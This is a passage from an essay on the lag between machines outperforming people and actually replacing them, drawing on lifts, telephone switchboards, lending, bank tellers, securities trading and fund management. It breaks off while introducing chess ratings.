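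weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, then moved to 152 after seeing advice of 163, gave the advice a weight of 9/20, or 45%. That was the average weight when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 30%, equivalent to moving to 149, when it was labeled as coming from a person.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's experiments, too, people who hadn't seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose themselves. In Logg's experiments, people relied on algorithms less when the alternative was their own judgement rather than a stranger's. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

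That last result matters most for the lag, because professionals often decide whether their workplace will adopt a formula. When Meehl returned to the subject in 1986, his explanations for their resistance included ignorance of the evidence, a feeling that equations dehumanise patients, fear of losing work and a threat to their self-image. A psychologist who trusts a formula may therefore still oppose it to protect a salary.

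### What patients want

Studies from 2025 suggest that the public has a small dislike of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people offered a human would respond more favourably than the average person offered an AI. The effect varied with the setting and with the name researchers gave the machine.

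Another analysis, of more than 160 studies, tried to explain the variation. Jackson Lu, a co-author of the analysis, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the decision doesn't need to be personal. MIT Sloan gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task where people favour AI. Medical care often doesn't meet the second condition, because patients want a doctor to consider their particular case.

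Language models show a similar bias when asked to rate their trust in a human and in an algorithm. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), larger models rated the human about 16 points higher and smaller models about 21 points higher. The models probably learned this bias from human writing, so it is at best indirect evidence of what people think.

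Patients are clearer about wanting a human reader. In a University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center survey of about 500 breast screening patients, published in 2025, fewer than 5% were comfortable with an AI reading their mammogram alone, while about 70% wanted it as a second reader alongside a radiologist. Wanting both is reasonable, particularly for patients who don't pay for the extra reading. But this preference can't explain much of the lag in radiology or ECG reading so far, because patients seldom choose who reads their tests and often never learn who did.

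### Lift operators

From the 1890s manufacturers sold push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves, mostly for private houses and small blocks of flats. Offices kept lift operators for another half-century. An operator drove the car with a lever, lined it up with the floor, worked the doors and decided which calls to answer.

People usually blame passengers' fears for the delay. Some passengers walked out when they found nobody at the controls. They worried that the car would fall, that the doors would close on them or that they would get stuck with nobody to help. Manufacturers responded with emergency telephones, prominent stop buttons and calm recorded instructions. The fear of falling was mistaken, because lifts had had automatic safety brakes since the 1850s that worked without the operator. Passengers had better reason to worry about getting stuck alone.

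Early push-button lifts had a more basic problem, however, because they handled only one call at a time. That was fine for four families but unworkable in a 30-storey office block during the morning rush. Controls that could run a bank of busy lifts without operators arrived around 1950, when an office building in Dallas opened with them. The lag is therefore about 80 years counted from the first push-button lifts, but only about 20 counted from when automatic lifts outperformed operators in offices.

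In September 1945, around 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike for about a week, keeping more than a million people from their offices. The strike gave landlords a strong reason to want driverless lifts, and it gave office workers a reason to put up with them. Driverless lifts became normal in new office buildings during the 1950s, and by the 1970s the operator's job had almost disappeared.

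Cost can explain most of a 20-year lag in the switch to automatic lifts, though fear may also have slowed it. To do without operators, a landlord had to replace a manual lift's controls and doors, so it made sense to wait until the old equipment wore out. Residents of small blocks had also been riding without operators for decades, so passengers evidently got used to it. A few expensive apartment buildings in New York still employ operators because the residents like having them and can afford them.

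### Credit scoring and mortgages

Lending is a good test of the view because formulas much like Burgess's replaced human judgement there. Loan officers used to rely on interviews, references and experience to decide who was a good risk. In 1941 the economist David Durand showed that statistics could help separate good instalment loans from bad ones. The company Fair, Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, and card issuers and shops adopted scoring over the next two decades. The general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989.

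Mortgage underwriting was automated later. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced programs that assess a whole application. Researchers at Freddie Mac reported in 2002 that such programs predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, and that this allowed lenders to approve more borrowers. By then automated underwriting was standard for ordinary mortgages. Underwriters still check documents and judge the applications the programs refer to them, but they no longer assess the risk of every routine loan.

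Borrowers may dislike formulas as much as patients do, but neither they nor most loan officers choose how a bank makes its decisions. The lender chooses, and because it loses money on every bad loan, it can use its own accounts to compare the formula with its staff. In medicine, the doctor whose judgement the formula would replace often decides whether to use it, and that doctor doesn't get a yearly count of wrong diagnoses. The liver formula fits this pattern too, since a national transplant system imposed it on doctors who each had reason to favour their own patients.

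Distrust therefore seems to keep people in a task mainly where those who distrust the machine control the decision. But the change can still be slow where they don't. Lending had none of the obstacles a reluctant doctor can create, yet 37 years passed between the first commercial scoring system and the mortgage programs. Lenders first needed computerised credit histories for most of the population, which credit bureaus took decades to build.

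## Telephone switchboards, and the view that work must first be reorganised

Some economists think slow preparation, like the credit bureaus' work on borrowing records, explains most long lags. In their view, a machine replaces people only after somebody has rebuilt the procedures, equipment and neighbouring jobs around it, which takes longer than inventing the machine. If they are right, the lag should be longer for tasks linked to many others than for tasks that stand alone, regardless of the law or how much people trust the machine.

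### Factories and the electric motor

The classic statement of this view is the economist Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Computers had spread through American offices in the 1980s without much effect on productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had been slow too. A working light bulb existed by 1879, and Edison's power stations in New York and London date from 1881. But in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

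A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how owners at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Owners later gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

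David blamed the delay mainly on the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new layout by building it in one industry after another. But for much of the period the motor also cost more. An engineer who compared costs in 1891 found steam cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power, and the price of electricity fell sharply only after about 1914.

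Motors also replaced steam engines more than they replaced people. David's case shows that getting the full benefit of a machine can take much longer than installing it.

### How a switch replaced an operator

Telephone operators are a closer match, because the machine took over a task that people were doing. In a big city, a caller gave an operator the name of an exchange and a four-digit number, and the operator usually passed the call to a second operator to complete. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket.

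Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. With later versions, callers used a dial. Dialling a 7 sent seven electrical pulses down the line, which moved a selector at the exchange seven steps. Each further digit narrowed the choice of lines until only one was left.

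AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, took most of a century to replace its switchboard operators with automatic switching. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reconstructs the history from the company's archives.

| Event | Year | Years until AT&T closed its last manual exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Strowger invents the automatic switch | 1889 | 89 |
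| AT&T advises its companies in the largest cities to convert | 1917 | 61 |
| AT&T opens its first dial exchange, in Norfolk, Virginia | 1919 | 59 |
| 32% of AT&T's telephones have dial service | 1930 | 48 |
| 60% have dial service | 1940 | 38 |
| The last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island, California | 1978 | 0 |

The 89 years overstate the lag, because operators were better than the early switches. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found no real savings and no improvement in service. Around 1917, the switches finally matched operators for speed and accuracy and promised to save money in large cities. That is roughly when machines became the better choice in practice there, which makes the lag 61 years. AT&T's engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

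### Why AT&T couldn't just buy the switch

AT&T had designed nearly everything else on the assumption that an operator would connect the call. Callers asked for an exchange by name, for example, but a dial had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let people dial the start of the name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges or put up new buildings, find other ways to time calls and help confused callers, and teach the public to dial. The new system moved much of the cost from wages to equipment, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

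Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might turn down a machine that is cheaper at its own task. Each activity in the business, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the shared task of switching calls. Its cost is

cost = 1 − *s* × (number of the two tasks automated) − *b*

where *s* is the saving from automating one task, and *b* is a bonus the company gets only if it does both tasks the same way, either by hand or by machine. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3.

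| What the company automates | Cost of each activity, before paying for equipment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| Switching only | 0.80 |
| Switching and the tasks linked to it | 0.30 |

Buying only the switch raises costs whenever *b* is larger than *s*. The company has to change everything or nothing, and changing everything means paying for far more equipment at once.

This differs from Deena Mousa's argument about radiologists, that a job is more than its main task. Operators had other duties too, but Feigenbaum and Gross do not think these were the real obstacle, because AT&T reassigned them to other workers when it converted an exchange. The difficulty lay in the links between switching and the rest of the business.

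### Why small towns came last

Feigenbaum and Gross think the need to reorganise work explains only part of AT&T's delay in automating its switchboards. They think it helps explain the first 30 years, when the automatic switch was also still poor, but they attribute the next 60 years mainly to the size of the towns.

An exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections. With 45,000 subscribers that is just over a billion, and with a hundredth as many subscribers it is about 101,000, roughly a ten-thousandth of the connections. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, as they assume, a switch saves a great deal of money in a city and very little in a small town. This assumption must exaggerate the difference, since nobody calls every other subscriber. Between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones in the country rose about tenfold, but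 the number of calls rose only about sixfold.

Larger cities tended to convert first, though, which fits the argument. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 people when its operators finally stopped connecting local calls.

So for most of the 61 years, AT&T kept operators in places where a switch wasn't yet worth the money. Once the company knew how to convert an exchange, preparing one took only two to three years, including getting regulators' approval and handing out the new telephones. Reorganisation can delay the first conversions by a decade or more, but it is a poor explanation for why the last ones came so late.

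AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly may not be a better explanation, because automation was also slow under state-owned postal services with different rules. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. These cases don't show whether competition would have been faster. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect it would have been slower, because rivals would have split the customers and left each company with fewer calls to pay for its switches.

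### What happened to the operators

In the final step at each exchange, which took only a few minutes, workers cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used newspaper reports and census records to compare cities that converted before 1940 with similar ones that had not. After conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies, and tended to keep older, more experienced women for this work. They also hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

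Ten years after a city converted, women who had been operators there at the time were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who entered the labour market after the change were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it, but more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers.

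Telephone operating lasted for decades as an occupation because cities converted to dial at different times, but an operator in any one city could lose her job overnight. The telephone industry employed nearly 190,000 operators in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. A Semafor article puts the number of switchboard workers in the 1950s at 340,000, which probably includes people who ran private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices. The article takes the slow decline that followed as a sign that most of today's workers will keep their jobs through the AI boom and that their children may not. That doesn't follow, because a slow national decline doesn't show that individual operators kept their jobs.

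### Cash machines and telephones in the bank

Bank tellers are the most popular example of workers who survived automation. The first American cash machine opened in 1969. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000 (Econlife, 2015). The usual explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Moore (2026) uses the story to argue for optimism in *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*. He reports that the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

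Those figures don't quite support the story. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 tellers, and 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, which is 7% fewer. The extra tellers must have come from somewhere else, or the figures cover different periods. The 5% rise in tellers over 17 years was also small compared with the growth in total American employment, which was about a quarter. Cash machines didn't remove the role, but there is little sign that they created jobs.

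In March 2026, the essayist David Oks argued in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that cash machines took over part of a teller's work in branches that still needed tellers, whereas smartphone banking gave customers little reason to visit a branch. He concludes that people lose their jobs to "paradigm replacement, not task automation".

The number of bank tellers fell by about 42%, from about 600,000 in 2010 (University of Michigan) to 347,400 in 2024 (New Bearings, relaying official statistics). Customers also moved away from branches, which were the main way of banking for 36% of customers in 2007 and 9% in 2025 (Schickling, 2026, in *Vanguard Chief Economist*).

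The evidence that the phone was responsible is weaker. In an extract on the website of Marcellus, an investment firm, Oks cites a fall in Bank of America's staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Those figures cover all staff, and the bank had other reasons to cut jobs because it had just absorbed two large companies in the financial crisis. The Algorithmic Bridge repeats Oks's figure that the bank closed 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. But Brookings found slightly more bank branches nationwide in 2017 than in 2007, the year the iPhone came out. Banks may have needed fewer tellers in each branch well before they closed it. They also needed changes in the law, including a 2003 act that helped customers deposit cheques by phone.

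Bank tellers have not disappeared either, 57 years after the first cash machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes their work as cashing cheques and taking deposits, though it expects their number to fall by another 13% between 2025 and 2035.

### Machines that fit the old procedures

AT&T had to rebuild so much because a switch couldn't hear a name, look up a number or write a ticket. An AI agent can do all three, and it can read the same emails as a clerk, fill in the same forms and use the same software, so an employer may not have to change anything else. Feigenbaum and Gross allow for adapting the technology to the firm in this way. In their model, a machine that works with manual billing as smoothly as an operator did would keep the bonus *b*. Automating switching alone would then cut the cost of each activity from 0.70 to 0.50, instead of raising it to 0.80.

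This should shorten the lag most in office work that is already done on a computer. The University of California, San Diego, replaced its outside chart reviewers with AI and a human check. The change may have been easier because the reviewers took in records, sent back answers and had few other links to the hospital's work.

Some procedures still assume a person, such as rules about who may see a file or approve a payment. An employer who replaces a clerk with an agent and changes nothing else may also gain little beyond the clerk's wages, just as mill owners gained little when they used a motor to turn the old shafts. But the clerk would lose the job whether or not the employer reorganised the work. If a machine fits into the existing way of working, people can stop doing a task long before anyone works out how to get the full benefit from the machine.

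### Gradual exit and sudden exit

An employer can also avoid the rebuilding by starting a new company, which has no old switchboards and no staff whose jobs depend on them. In the mathematical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), people could leave work gradually, as existing firms hand tasks to AI and keep some of their staff, or suddenly, when firms made up of AI agents drive the others out of business.

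In the model's main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, which is low if either average is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people working alone but less competent than the team, so tests that compare one machine with one person would not show that the team is better.

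Firms in the model can't grow for ever, because people lose time and information in dealing with each other. The size at which output per worker is highest is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* measures how well the members coordinate. People with a *c* of 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 there is no limit. A small improvement near 1 can thus turn an industry of small human firms into one dominated by a giant made of AI agents. Until then, even large gains in the agents' skill at each task may change employment only slowly.

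Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They think current AI is fairly poor at coordinating, and cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks. They also assume that anyone can start a firm and sell to the same customers. A company without doctors couldn't do that in American radiology, where Medicare won't pay for a scan that no physician has read.

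Neither telephones nor banking followed the sudden route. Much of the shrinking in banking came from established banks closing their own branches. In telephones, AT&T had rivals that might have forced it to automate sooner. A few small independent companies installed Strowger's switches decades before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where they couldn't staff a switchboard all night. But AT&T refused to connect its customers to rivals outside its network, and it bought many of the independents.

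## Securities trading, and the view that competition removes people quickly

Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have made AT&T automate faster. According to the sixth explanation for the lag, competition would speed up automation in most industries. On this view, a firm replaces its people within a few years, whatever anyone prefers, if three conditions hold: it keeps the money a machine makes, it can quickly tell that the machine is better, and it will lose business to rivals that use one. If people stay much longer, at least one of those conditions must be missing.

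Securities trading ought to meet all of these conditions. A bank keeps what its trading software earns, adds up its profits every evening and competes with firms that can buy the same computers. But trading consists of several tasks, and people have given them up at very different speeds. Brokers on an exchange floor matched buyers with sellers by shouting and using hand signals. Market makers offer to buy a share at, say, $20.00 and sell it at $20.02, and keep the difference. Execution traders take a large order from a client and split it into smaller trades. Fund managers choose what to buy.

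Matching orders is the easiest task to automate. A computer makes a trade whenever the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest offer. If two bids or two offers have the same price, the earlier one goes first.

### IBM's auction

Quoting prices takes more judgement. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001), by a team at IBM, reported the first experiment in which people and software agents traded in the same market. In a continuous double auction, which most exchanges use, anyone can post a bid or an offer at any time. In the experiment, each buyer had a private value for a unit, each seller had a private cost, and they kept the difference between that figure and the trade price.

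IBM tested two kinds of agent. The first started with a preset profit margin and adjusted it in response to other trades. With a margin of 10%, a buyer with a limit of $2.00 would bid $1.80. The second used recent trades to estimate the chance that someone would accept each possible price, and chose the price with the highest expected profit. For example, it would choose a 60% chance of making 20 cents, worth 12 cents on average, over a 90% chance of making 10 cents, worth 9 cents on average.

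There were six runs, each with as many people as agents. The researchers made the agents pause for about one or five seconds at a time so that people could keep up, but the agents still outperformed the people in every run. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) reports an average profit of 10,381 for the agents and 7,358 for the people, a difference of 41%. The people made 87.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the price that balances supply and demand. The agents made 102.6%, which is possible because they also profited from the people's mistakes.

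Nobody repeated the experiment for a decade. Then *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reported nine sessions at Bristol, each with six people and six agents. The agents earned 20% more than the people on average, with a margin of 9% for one of IBM's original strategies and 27% for the newest strategy. The participants had never traded electronically for a living and had under half an hour's training, so the sessions didn't test the agents against qualified people. *Why Robots Failed* reports that people could sometimes beat agents that handled one order at a time, but never agents that handled several.

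The auction also left out the hardest part of a market maker's job. Everyone in it knew what a unit was worth to them, but a real market maker can lose heavily by buying from someone who has heard bad news first, so the IBM result is a first win at a simplified version of the task. But banks needed laboratory evidence less than hospitals do, because they could try an algorithm with a little of their own money and see what it earned.

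### Selling 50,000 shares

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 50,000 shares. The best bid is $20.00, but for only 5,000 shares. Below it are bids for 10,000 at $19.95, 15,000 at $19.90 and 20,000 at $19.80. Selling everything at once would raise $994,000, $6,000 less than if every share sold at $20.00. If the fund waits, new buyers may arrive, but the price may also fall for reasons unrelated to the sale.

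A common algorithm sells a fixed share of whatever the market has just traded, here 10%:

| Time | Shares traded in the previous five minutes | Shares the algorithm sells | Left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| 10:05 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 43,000 |
| 10:10 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 37,000 |
| 10:15 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 35,000 |

It breaks each of these amounts into orders of a few hundred shares, so that other traders don't notice a big seller. If the fund gets $19.97 on average, the sale costs it $1,500 instead of $6,000. Human traders used to do the same by telephone, and a good one could also sense when to stop. But one person can handle only a limited number of orders at a time, and brokers began offering clients algorithms for the routine ones around 2000.

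### Trading floors in Europe and Chicago

The London Stock Exchange put its market makers' prices on screens in October 1986, and its trading floor emptied within months. Dealers continued to do the work elsewhere, setting the prices themselves and agreeing trades by telephone.

Futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, came closer to a direct contest between people and machines. London's futures exchange, LIFFE, traded contracts on German government bonds in a pit. A fully electronic exchange in Frankfurt launched a rival contract in 1990. Trading in Frankfurt was cheaper, yet LIFFE still had about two-thirds of the business in early 1997. By mid-1998 Frankfurt had nearly all of it. The Paris futures exchange introduced screens beside its pits in April 1998 and closed the pits about two months later.

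The view predicts the speed of the collapse but not the seven years before it. Traders want to be where other traders are, because they can buy and sell there without moving the price. A better exchange can therefore struggle for years, until enough traders have moved that the rest have to follow.

Chicago took longer. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had an electronic system, Globex, from 1992, but in 2001 screens handled only about a fifth of the volume at the Mercantile Exchange and the Chicago Board of Trade, according to a news story that the Malaysian Palm Oil Board reposted. Emboldened by a good year, pit traders were resisting faster automation and fighting its supporters for control of the Mercantile Exchange. Members had traditionally owned both exchanges, and many worked in the pits, so the people whom screens would replace had a say in whether to use them. The Mercantile Exchange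 became a shareholder-owned company in 2000 and sold shares to the public in 2002.

The two exchanges merged in 2007 as CME Group. When CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits, they handled 1% of its futures volume. The South China Morning Post's *Chicago futures pits closing bell rings for last time* reports that they closed that July, after 167 years of open-outcry trading in Chicago. This was 23 years after Globex started, but most of the trading had moved long before.

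### How New York's specialists lost their place

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a single specialist ran the auction for each stock. The specialist matched orders and had to buy or sell with their firm's money when nobody else would. Specialists also saw incoming orders before other traders did, and in 2004 five specialist firms paid about $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of customers.

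Electronic markets could already fill orders faster than the New York Stock Exchange, but an old rule still sent many orders there. Other markets generally could not trade at a worse price than the exchange was offering, even when a person there took several seconds to respond. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed this with Regulation NMS, which it adopted in 2005 and brought into force over the next two years. Under the new rule, markets had to respect a rival's better price only if a computer could trade at it immediately.

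The exchange automated most of its trading in 2006 and early 2007, as the rule was coming in, but its share of trading in its listed stocks still fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, according to SEC figures. The time to fill a small order fell from about 10 seconds to 0.7. In 2008 the exchange replaced the specialists with "designated market makers", who quote mostly by algorithm and no longer see orders first. By 2010 the SEC thought that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, accounted for more than half of US share volume.

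Competition removed the specialists within a few years, but only after a regulator let rivals reach their customers. Regulation has the opposite effect in ECG reading, where Medicare's rules protect the person doing the task. The machines were not better in every respect. The economists Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton found that automation at the NYSE made prices more accurate but widened the gap between buying and selling prices, so customers paid a little more for faster trading.

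### Goldman's 600 traders

The best-known figure about automation on Wall Street is that Goldman Sachs's New York desk for trading US shares went from 600 people at its height in 2000 to two by 2017. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported the figure, which comes from a talk that Marty Chavez, then the bank's deputy chief financial officer, gave at Harvard in January 2017. Business Insider cites a Credit Suisse report that puts the remaining number at "fewer than 10". The Credit Suisse analysts had also talked to Chavez, so their report doesn't independently confirm the 600.

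The fall is real whichever number is right, but it describes one desk and is measured from the top of a stock market boom. If we include the 200 computer engineers who supported the desk, it went from 600 people to about 200, a drop of two-thirds. Goldman as a whole grew from about 22,600 employees to about 34,400 over the same period. Few of the traders can have become engineers, so the new jobs did little for them, but people exaggerate when they quote the figure as the fate of all bank traders.

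The desk is still a good example for the view that competition removes people quickly. Shares in large companies trade constantly, so an algorithm has plenty of data, and the bank could compare profits with traders' pay. The lag was at most 16 years, counted from IBM's experiment.

### Who still trades in 2026

The NYSE is the only US stock exchange that still has a trading floor. People there matter most at the opening and closing auctions and when a company first sells shares to the public, and trading between the auctions is mostly electronic, according to SIFMA's *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*.

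The pandemic tested whether the NYSE needed floor brokers. The exchange closed its floor in March 2020 and ran electronically for two months. The Information reported at the time that about a third of the trades in the last minutes of the day relied on floor brokers. Yet the exchange kept working, which suggests that most customers found another way to trade. After some brokers returned, the NYSE pointed out that they handled more than 27% of the volume in two difficult auctions, for shares in Hertz and LATAM Airlines, which had just filed for bankruptcy.

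Floor brokers can tell a client what other traders are saying and doing, which Markets Media's *Trading Loses Color* describes as perhaps the most valuable thing people provide. But the article also reports that some types of order weren't available when the floor was closed. Brokers therefore get part of their business because exchange rules reserve those orders for them, so their share of trading doesn't measure how much their judgement is worth.

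Trading in options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a set price, has kept more people. CME closed its remaining pits in March 2020. It later reopened the one for options on short-term interest rates and announced that the others would stay closed (CME Group, 2021). In January 2026, traders exchanged 13.0 million of the main contracts, options linked to a benchmark rate called SOFR, in that pit and 8.8 million on screens (CME Group, 2026). The pit's volume was up 21% in a year, though its share had fallen from 66% to 60%. Futures on the same rate traded almost entirely on screens.

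The usual explanation is that options traders often want a single price for a package of several contracts, and a broker can get one by asking a crowd of experts. This is plausible but incomplete, because in the same month traders bought and sold 22 million options on ten-year Treasury notes even though CME had never reopened the pit for them. Those traders may have preferred the pit while it was open, but they were able to trade without it.

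Traders on the floor of the Chicago exchange Cboe handled about 16% of its trading in S&P 500 options in early 2026 and 39% of its trading in options on the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices. Those proportions rose to 23% and 54% on 14 April, a record day for the exchange's index options, according to Markets Media's *Cboe Reports Record Daily Proprietary Index Options Volume* (2026). Contracts with more than a month to run drove the floor's trading that day. Customers apparently turn to people more when orders are large and the market is moving.

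People also trade assets that seldom change hands. Many corporate bonds go for days without a trade, so algorithms have no recent price to learn from, and dealers have reason to telephone likely buyers. Other staff set limits on how much risk the algorithms may take and monitor their trading as it happens. European rules have required both since 2018, along with a way to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once.

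### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator traced the trigger to a fund manager selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth $4.1 billion. Its algorithm worked like the one in the pension fund example. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

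That rule goes wrong when the volume doesn't come from real buyers. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, trading 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and it finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that did consider price and time.

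CME's system stopped the fall in futures by automatically pausing trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to rise. On the NYSE, trading in some stocks switched to a slower mode so that people could find a price, but orders could meanwhile go to other exchanges. Afterwards, exchange officials cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent.

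Regulators responded mostly by adding automatic limits. Within weeks they introduced a five-minute pause for any large stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes, and they later replaced it with price bands outside which nobody could trade. They also required brokers to have systems that block erroneous orders before they reach an exchange.

Knight Capital, one of the largest American market makers, had such a duty and failed at it in August 2012. Its technicians installed new software on only seven of eight servers. New orders activated an old, unused function on the eighth server, which kept trading without registering that the orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes it made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

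People had several chances to prevent this. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. When staff did respond, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, and a rival acquired it the year after the error.

Automatic limits can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, they stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the affected shares. Regulators adjusted the limits rather than handing the trading back to people. The accidents created work for staff who test software, set limits and decide when to shut a system down, but a firm that gave up its algorithms would have lost its customers to competitors that kept theirs.

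### Why stock pickers stayed

Fund management has plenty of competition and publishes its results every day, so on this view people should have left it quickly too. In 1968 the economist Michael Jensen found that 115 American mutual funds had earned about 1.1 percentage points a year less, after costs, than the market would have paid for the same risk. From 1976 investors could buy an ordinary index fund, which holds the shares in an index in proportion to their value and needs nobody to pick them.

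The economist William Sharpe gave a simple argument for why index funds tend to beat stock pickers. All investors together own the market, so before costs they earn the market's return. Index funds earn that return too, so everyone else must also earn it on average. If the market returns 7%, customers keep 6.95% in an index fund that charges 0.05%, and an average of 6.35% with stock pickers who charge 0.65%. Over 15 years, roughly nine in ten American funds that pick large-company shares have trailed the S&P 500.

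Index funds overtook actively managed funds in total US assets around the end of 2023. But stock pickers still manage trillions of dollars, so the lag since Jensen's study is at least 58 years.

Daily results are less useful here than they sound, because luck swamps them. The number of results needed to be reasonably sure of a difference is about

results needed = (2 × noise / difference)²

where noise is the standard deviation of a single result. Suppose a fund trails the index by 0.6 points a year on average, but its yearly result typically differs from that average by 5 points. An investor would need about 280 years of results to be sure the fund was worse. Now suppose an execution algorithm saves 0.01% on each order, and the cost of an order varies by 0.5%. The bank would need 10,000 orders, which a desk that handles 1,000 a day would collect in two weeks.

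Investors could look at the record of all funds together instead, and many have. Those who stay with managed funds may think they can pick one of the few that beat the index. The fund company has little reason to correct them, because it earns its fee whether or not the fund beats the index. In credit scoring, by contrast, the lender that chose the formula also bore the losses from bad loans.

A 1980 argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gives good reason to think that stock picking can never disappear. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would. If everyone held index funds, a person who read company accounts could make easy money. Some of this research must therefore continue, but people needn't do it. Quantitative funds, which choose investments with statistical models, have grown by doing much of it with computers.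 The most successful of them, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, had stopped managing outsiders' money by 2005, so most investors can't replace their stock picker with it.

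## Chess, and whether a person still improves on the machine

Many investors stay with a stock picker because they believe a good one can still beat the index. If people do improve on a machine's results, employers have an obvious reason to keep paying them, and none of the six explanations is needed. Chess is a good test of this because every game has a clear result and people have been entering tournaments with computer help since 1998.

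### Elo ratings and the machine's lead

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A beginner has about 800 points and a strong club player about 1800. The ratings predict a player's average score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own.

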